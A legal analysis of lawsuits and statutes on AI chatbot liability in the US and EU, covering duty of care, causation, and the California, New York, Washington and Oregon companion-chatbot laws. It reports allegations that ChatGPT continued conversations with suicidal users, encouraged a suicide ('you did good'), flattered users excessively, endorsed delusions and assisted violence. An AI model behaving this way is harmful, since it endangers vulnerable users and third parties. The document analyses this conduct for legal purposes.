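Judge Conway's distinction in *Garcia* between defects in an app and the ideas expressed in it resembles an earlier one the Ninth Circuit drew in *Winters v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The court refused to apply strict liability to the ideas in a book, but suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might be different.

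Eric Goldman thinks a chatbot's design can't be separated from its content. One argument for his view is that a chatbot injures people through what it says. Whether a memory feature contributes to a user's despair, for example, depends on what it stores.

Plaintiffs answer by pointing to features they can describe without mentioning any message, such as missing age checks, poor reporting tools and the chatbot's memory. In 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal social-media cases, examined the platforms' features one by one. She let claims continue over age verification, parental controls and reporting tools, all of which a company can fix without suppressing ideas.

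The Habib case shows the strength and the limits of this answer. Mathias mentioned a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius. His family alleges that ChatGPT then took on the role of a philosophy mentor and described the philosopher Seneca as dying in "classic Stoic fashion". A library book might express the same view of Seneca, and imposing liability for it would punish an idea. But the family also alleges that ChatGPT kept talking after Mathias asked whether he should kill himself, and that it went along when he wanted to schedule posts to appear after his death. These allegations concern what the system did after a child disclosed that he was in danger, and OpenAI could change that behaviour without restricting what ChatGPT says about Seneca.

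A chatbot's excessive agreement is harder to classify as design or content. It resembles a design flaw because it favors no particular opinion, but a jury cannot tell whether it harmed a particular user without reading and judging the messages. Courts may therefore find the distinction workable for age checks and crisis responses but unreliable for a chatbot's tone.

### The European approach

The European Union has settled the product question by legislation. Under the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), "product" includes software, and the recitals confirm that this covers AI systems and online software. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still governs older products, though a substantial update to a chatbot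 can count as a new release.

A claimant can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the claimant shows that this is likely. A third person's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, which would help someone like the invented neighbour. But the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product, so European courts will also face disputes over whether a claim concerns a defect or ideas.

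### The case for a duty of care, and the case against

In a negligence claim, much depends on whether the court thinks the developer created a danger or merely failed to prevent one. California law generally requires people to take reasonable care when their own conduct creates a risk, but it imposes no general duty to control or rescue others.

Plaintiffs say that OpenAI created the danger by designing the replies, and could foresee that some users would be suicidal, deluded or violent. They also say that the company can learn about particular threats because it monitors conversations. In some cases they allege that it was notified directly. Paul Hebert, who sued in May 2026, alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four notifications about suicide in 2025, according to Tech Observer.

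The best precedent for a duty to protect outsiders is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told his psychologist that he meant to kill a woman whom the psychologist could easily have identified. Campus police briefly detained the man. He later killed the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, whom nobody had warned. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious threat to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

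*Tarasoff* rested on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and OpenAI is not a therapist. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the same court refused to impose a duty to prevent suicide on pastors who had counselled a young man. But the pastors had not encouraged him to die, and the court worried that such a duty would discourage volunteers from offering comfort, a concern that carries less weight for a company that sells subscriptions.

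Privacy and scale weigh against a duty to report. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Sending police to even a small fraction of them would mean many unnecessary and sometimes dangerous visits, and people might stop confiding in anyone. Two users have already sued OpenAI over human review, accusing it of misleading them about privacy while "strangers" at outside companies read millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A duty that applied only to companies that monitor conversations would also give companies a reason not to monitor them.

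These objections are much weaker against a duty to design the replies carefully, because a chatbot can stop endorsing a plan for violence without reporting anyone.

### Three disputes over duty

Vandana Joshi's husband, Tiru Chabba, died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In her lawsuit, she alleges that the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. Ikner has pleaded not guilty. Joshi's lawyers, quoted by News From The States, call ChatGPT's responses the foreseeable result of a system built to keep users engaged. Reese Gourley, a survivor, sued in August, according to *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026).

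Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) gives some support to OpenAI's argument, in its September motion, that it could not have foreseen the attack. Most people who contemplate suicide do not become mass shooters, and someone afraid of school shootings might ask what would happen after one at Florida State. Joshi needs to show that the questions together amounted to a warning, although no single question did. She also faces a 1991 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to adopt *Tarasoff*. Florida's more general rule helps her, because a defendant whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk owes a duty to people within it. A claim that OpenAI built a dangerous system therefore looks stronger than a claim that it should have called the police.

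The Soelberg killing has produced two suits because his estate and that of his mother, Adams, are separate plaintiffs. The bank representing Adams's estate is part of the San Francisco state proceeding, while Soelberg's estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal case in favor of the state one. He refused because a design that encouraged Soelberg's suicide might not have caused his mother's death, and OpenAI might have known of one risk but not the other. Soelberg's estate can more simply argue that OpenAI owed him a duty of care, because he was a user. Adams's estate must show that OpenAI should have foreseen danger to other people, unless ChatGPT is a product and the estate can recover for her as a bystander.

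The stalking case filed in April 2026 comes closest to *Tarasoff*. The plaintiff was an identifiable target, and she says she had reported her former boyfriend to OpenAI the previous November. OpenAI says it first learned of the situation on 8 April, the day before she sued, and suspended his account then. The parties therefore disagree about the most important fact, which is when OpenAI knew. After she sued, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. That emergency order did not decide whether the company had owed her a duty. But if her account is right, OpenAI had a specific complaint about a named victim and could have closed the account, so the worries about mass surveillance hardly apply.

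### Did the chatbot cause the harm?

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause. Under an older California rule, a negligent defendant is not liable if the person who died understood the act and could have resisted the impulse, but is not shielded if the negligence produced an uncontrollable impulse. This rule could favor a plaintiff whose relative was psychotic over one whose child seemed composed. Families have a stronger argument when the conduct was careless because it created a risk of suicide, as when a hospital leaves a suicidal patient unsupervised. They can make the same argument about a chatbot that continues as before after a user says he wants to die.

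Crimes by other people raise a similar problem. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using FaceTime hit a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Her parents argued that Apple had designed a way to lock the app for people who were driving but had not used it. A California appeals court held that Apple owed the family no duty and that the driver's conduct, not the app's design, was the legal cause. OpenAI can cite that decision against Adams's estate, and the estate can answer that FaceTime did not urge the driver to look at his phone.

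In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI also blamed Adam, arguing that he had broken its terms of use, and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Misuse is a complete defense in California only if the maker could not have foreseen it, and OpenAI could foresee teenagers ignoring its terms. A jury might still reduce the damages for a user's own fault. The repeated referrals help OpenAI more on whether it breached its duty of care, because they show that a safeguard was working, but the Raines can argue that a system that detected the danger so often should have ended the conversation.

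Some plaintiffs also invoke criminal law. Four of eight early suits described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) rely on negligence per se, which lets a court presume carelessness when a defendant has violated a safety statute. All four cite California's ban on deliberately aiding, advising or encouraging suicide, and one also cites the state's involuntary manslaughter law.

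The encouragement alleged in these cases can be very direct. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that ChatGPT's last message to him included the words "you did good". It is harder to show that the encouragement was given "deliberately", as the statute requires. In *McCollum*, the suit over Ozzy Osbourne's music, the court read the statute to require active and intentional participation in the events leading to a suicide. ChatGPT took part in Shamblin's last conversation in a way that recorded music could not, but his parents still have to prove that the company had the necessary intent. Manslaughter requires only criminal negligence, so it may be the more promising statute. Even then, negligence per se creates only a presumption of carelessness, and the parents would still have to prove that the carelessness caused the death.

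### Suppliers of the underlying model

Many chatbot apps run on a model that another company built. American law generally protects the maker of a sound component from liability when someone else puts it into a dangerous product. The maker can be liable if the component was already defective when supplied, or if the maker took a substantial part in designing the finished product. A model supplier therefore has a good defense if its customer instructed an ordinary model to play a jealous lover who never lets a conversation end, but a much weaker one if the model endorses delusions in every app that uses it.

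A supplier can also be liable for helping another company do wrong, as Google allegedly did in *Garcia*. According to Tech Justice Law, the plaintiff alleged that Google actually knew of the danger and gave significant assistance. Merely renting out computers without that knowledge should not be enough for liability. Microsoft's position in the San Francisco cases will depend on similar facts. Adams's estate alleges that Microsoft approved the release of GPT-4o although it knew that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. If the estate can prove that, Microsoft will struggle to present itself as a passive investor.

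## What do companion-chatbot laws and public enforcers require?

Companion-chatbot laws set out in advance some of the precautions a company must take, whereas a jury in a negligence or product liability case decides what a careful company would have done only after someone has been hurt. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve states that had passed such laws by September 2026, though only those of New York, California and Hawaii had taken effect. State attorneys general, meanwhile, are suing under consumer-protection laws that predate chatbots.

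### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California, so a company that builds such a platform on someone else's model is an operator. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. It also excludes video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and voice-activated speakers that do not form relationships with their users.

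If a chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, the operator must say clearly that it is not. The operator must also disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. It may not let the chatbot talk to anyone unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish details of the protocol on its website.

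An operator has further duties towards a user it knows is a minor. It must disclose that the user is talking to AI and, at least every three hours, remind the user that the chatbot is not human and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Because these duties depend on the operator knowing that the user is a minor, an operator that never asks users their age may avoid them.

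From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. Operators must describe their protocols and disclose how many crisis referrals they issued. That number will be hard to interpret, since a high count could mean that detection works well or that many users are in distress.

If a chatbot encourages a suicide despite a serious, published protocol, its operator can argue that it complied with SB 243 because the law requires it to maintain a protocol, not to prevent every harmful message. The family could answer that a protocol that stops working in long conversations does not qualify as one for "preventing" such content. No court appears to have considered this question, and no suit under SB 243 appears to have been reported.

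### One violation or thirty?

Under SB 243, anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can sue. The injury must be concrete, so a user who was merely not shown a required notice probably cannot sue. But it need not be financial, whereas California's general unfair-competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. A successful plaintiff can obtain an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

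Suppose an operator knows that a user is 15 but never built the three-hour reminder. The boy chats for four hours on each of thirty nights, loses sleep and needs treatment costing $4,000. If failing to build the reminder is one violation, the statutory minimum is $1,000, so he recovers his actual loss of $4,000. If each night is a separate violation, the minimum is $30,000, and he recovers that instead. For 10,000 users with the same history, the minimums would total $10 million on the first reading and $300 million on the second. How violations are counted would matter much less to the family of a child who died, because their actual damages would probably exceed either minimum.

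SB 243 does not define "violation". In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), the California Supreme Court counted violations of a false-advertising law by the number of victims, not the number of false statements. Operators would prefer to count by victim. The boy's lawyers could reply that *Jayhill* concerned penalties sought by the state, and that the operator broke the law again each night because SB 243 requires a reminder every three hours.

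SB 243 will not help most of the families who filed the first lawsuits. California courts presume that a new statute does not apply to earlier conduct, and Adam Raine, for example, died in April 2025, before SB 243 took effect. But the statute expressly preserves other legal remedies, so later plaintiffs can combine claims under it with negligence and product liability claims.

### General assistants and encouragement of violence

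SB 243 probably covers ChatGPT. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that its definition of a companion chatbot concerns what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose, so it likely covers some general-purpose chatbots. ChatGPT can remember past conversations and respond with apparent sympathy. OpenAI could cite the exclusion for productivity tools, but that applies to bots used "only" for the listed purposes, and many people also use ChatGPT for company. OpenAI's better argument is that "capable of meeting a user's social needs" is too vague to cover an assistant sold mainly for work and study.

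The companies have reason to care about these definitions. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules in ways that exempt some of their key products.

Even if SB 243 covers a chatbot, its protocol requirement concerns only suicide and self-harm. An operator can comply with it without any plan for a user who wants to attack someone, commit fraud or make a bomb. Anyone injured by a violation of the statute can sue, including someone who never used the chatbot, but the hypothetical neighbour would struggle to identify a violation. His attacker was an adult who expressed no wish to harm himself. Unless the attacker believed he was talking to a human, the operator could have followed every rule in the statute while its chatbot helped him plan the attack.

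### The 2026 amendment

On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which partly fills this gap for children. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators that allow child users must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from encouraging children to harm themselves or to cause physical or severe emotional harm to others. They must take similar measures to prevent it from flattering children excessively, simulating romance, claiming to be conscious, or discouraging children from confiding in an appropriate adult.

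Several of the new rules address features that the plaintiffs in San Francisco blame for deaths. By default, operators must turn off a chatbot's memory of past conversations for children, with some allowance for 16- and 17-year-olds. They must also limit children to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. If an operator determines that a child is in imminent danger of suicide, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

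Operators must determine users' ages or apply the children's protections to everyone, so they can no longer avoid their duties by not asking users' ages. If a phone or computer's operating system cannot supply a user's age, Eichen and Leong expect the standard for determining it to come from the attorney general's pending social media rules. Under the draft rules, a user's own statement of age is not enough.

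If the invented attacker had been 16, the new law, Adam's Law, would have applied, but the neighbour still could not have sued under it. Only a harmed child, or a parent or guardian on the child's behalf, can bring a private suit, and the $1,000 minimum is gone. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Adam's Law also leaves other remedies intact, so the neighbour could sue for negligence and cite a violation as evidence of carelessness.

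According to CalMatters' record of the bill, an earlier version included punitive damages and a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of specified harms to minors. Lawmakers dropped both provisions. The general duty would have covered dangers that lawmakers had not anticipated.

When Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, it repeals SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder, but most of the replacements don't start until 1 July. For those six months, California children will apparently have only the protections that SB 243 gives every user.

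### New York, Washington and Oregon

New York's first companion-chatbot law has been in force since 5 November 2025. It requires protocols for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts, referrals to crisis services, and regular reminders that the user is not talking to a human, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The state attorney general enforces it.

A second New York law, signed on 28 October 2026, prohibits companion chatbots from using a dozen "unsafe" features with users under 18. These include pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The attorney general can also sue under this law, and penalties could include damages, destruction of data and closure of the chatbot (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

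Laws in Washington and Oregon take effect on the same day. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* describes Washington's definition of a companion chatbot as broad, like California's, and Oregon's as narrower, with more exemptions. Washington will require hourly reminders for minors and protocols for eating disorders as well as suicide. Oregon will require operators to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*.

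Oregon and Washington both allow private suits. Oregon's law provides statutory damages, a fixed sum that plaintiffs can recover without proving how much they lost (IAPP's *A view from DC*). Washington's attorney general can also enforce its law, and courts there can award up to three times a plaintiff's actual damages, with the increase capped at $25,000 (Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*). But Washington's law relies on the state's Consumer Protection Act, which compensates injury to "business or property", so a bereaved family might recover subscription fees under that act and still need a negligence or product liability claim for the death itself.

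### Objections to the new laws

One objection is that the laws are vague. SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" without naming any, so a small operator may not know whether its method is good enough. Adam's Law has drawn the opposite complaint. Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called it overly prescriptive, according to a California Assembly analysis. Some vagueness seems tolerable, because methods are improving and a statute that named one would soon be out of date. Vagueness is also little excuse for large companies, since OpenAI already publishes estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning.

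Operators cannot identify children without checking everyone, so age checks affect adults too. Facial scans and identity documents create privacy risks, and some adults will stop using a service that demands them. To address these problems, New York requires providers to offer at least one method that does not use government identification and to delete the age data afterwards. California lets operators avoid checks by giving everyone the children's protections, but few adults would accept a two-hour daily limit that they could lift only by proving their age.

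Companies may also argue that mandatory notices force them to speak. NetChoice, a technology trade group, is making this argument against a California law requiring mental health warnings on social media, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. A notice that a chatbot is not human should be easier to defend because it is short, factual and hard to dispute. The rules on what a chatbot may say to a child look more vulnerable. A ban on "excessive praise" requires the state to judge the content of a conversation, and if courts treat chatbot output as speech, California will have to justify the ban under the First Amendment.

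The American Innovators Network opposed Adam's Law, arguing that it would burden startups disproportionately. Lawmakers exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from the law's independent audits until 2032, but these companies must still assess risks, build parental controls and test their designs. The exemption also excuses some companies whose products may most need auditing, since an app can have many vulnerable users but little revenue. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego, by contrast, objected that a companion bill did not go far enough, according to another California Assembly analysis.

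### Suits by state attorneys general

Florida filed a consumer-protection suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026. The state challenges their marketing and alleges that they suppressed internal safety warnings and that ChatGPT collects children's data without meaningful parental oversight (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). In September, a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

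On 28 September, Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The court appears not to have ruled. The restriction on model development is unusually broad for a consumer-protection suit, where an order to stop making false claims would normally address the deception.

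Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents, while ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted with violence and suicide. They also object to OpenAI's collection of children's data, and Iowa brings a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents.

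Consumer law lets the states avoid some problems that private plaintiffs face. A state can generally win by proving that OpenAI misled the public, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Section 230 does not protect a company's own marketing, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertisements. The states still have to identify misleading claims that mattered to customers. A court might dismiss a general assurance of safety as sales talk. OpenAI's pledge to devote more computing power to safety research is specific enough to check, but few parents chose ChatGPT because of it. The app's age rating of 12 or 13 and over may be the states' best example, because it is specific and aimed at families.

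OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and the states' allegations may all concern earlier events. That timing would help OpenAI more in opposing an injunction than in avoiding penalties for past conduct. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, has reported that some of the new protections do not work as intended.

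In August, coordinated state suits led Meta to agree to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. The settlement ended a trial over teenage social media addiction before a verdict.

### The Federal Trade Commission and Congress

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News. A subpoena requires a company to hand over evidence but is not an accusation that the company broke the law.

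Congress has considered going further. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective designs and inadequate warnings. That would settle the question before Judge Schulman in the plaintiffs' favor. A month later, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors and make it a crime to offer a chatbot knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it encourages suicide or imminent violence. Because it requires only recklessness, the bill could cover companies that existing laws on aiding crime do not. In 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal also proposed ending Section 230 protection against claims about generative AI, but that bill lapsed when the last Congress ended.

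Other proposals would override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft federal legislation that would override them, except for those on child safety. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the companion-chatbot laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

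Neither the AI LEAD Act nor the GUARD Act appears to have become law. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though a member of the next Congress could reintroduce it.
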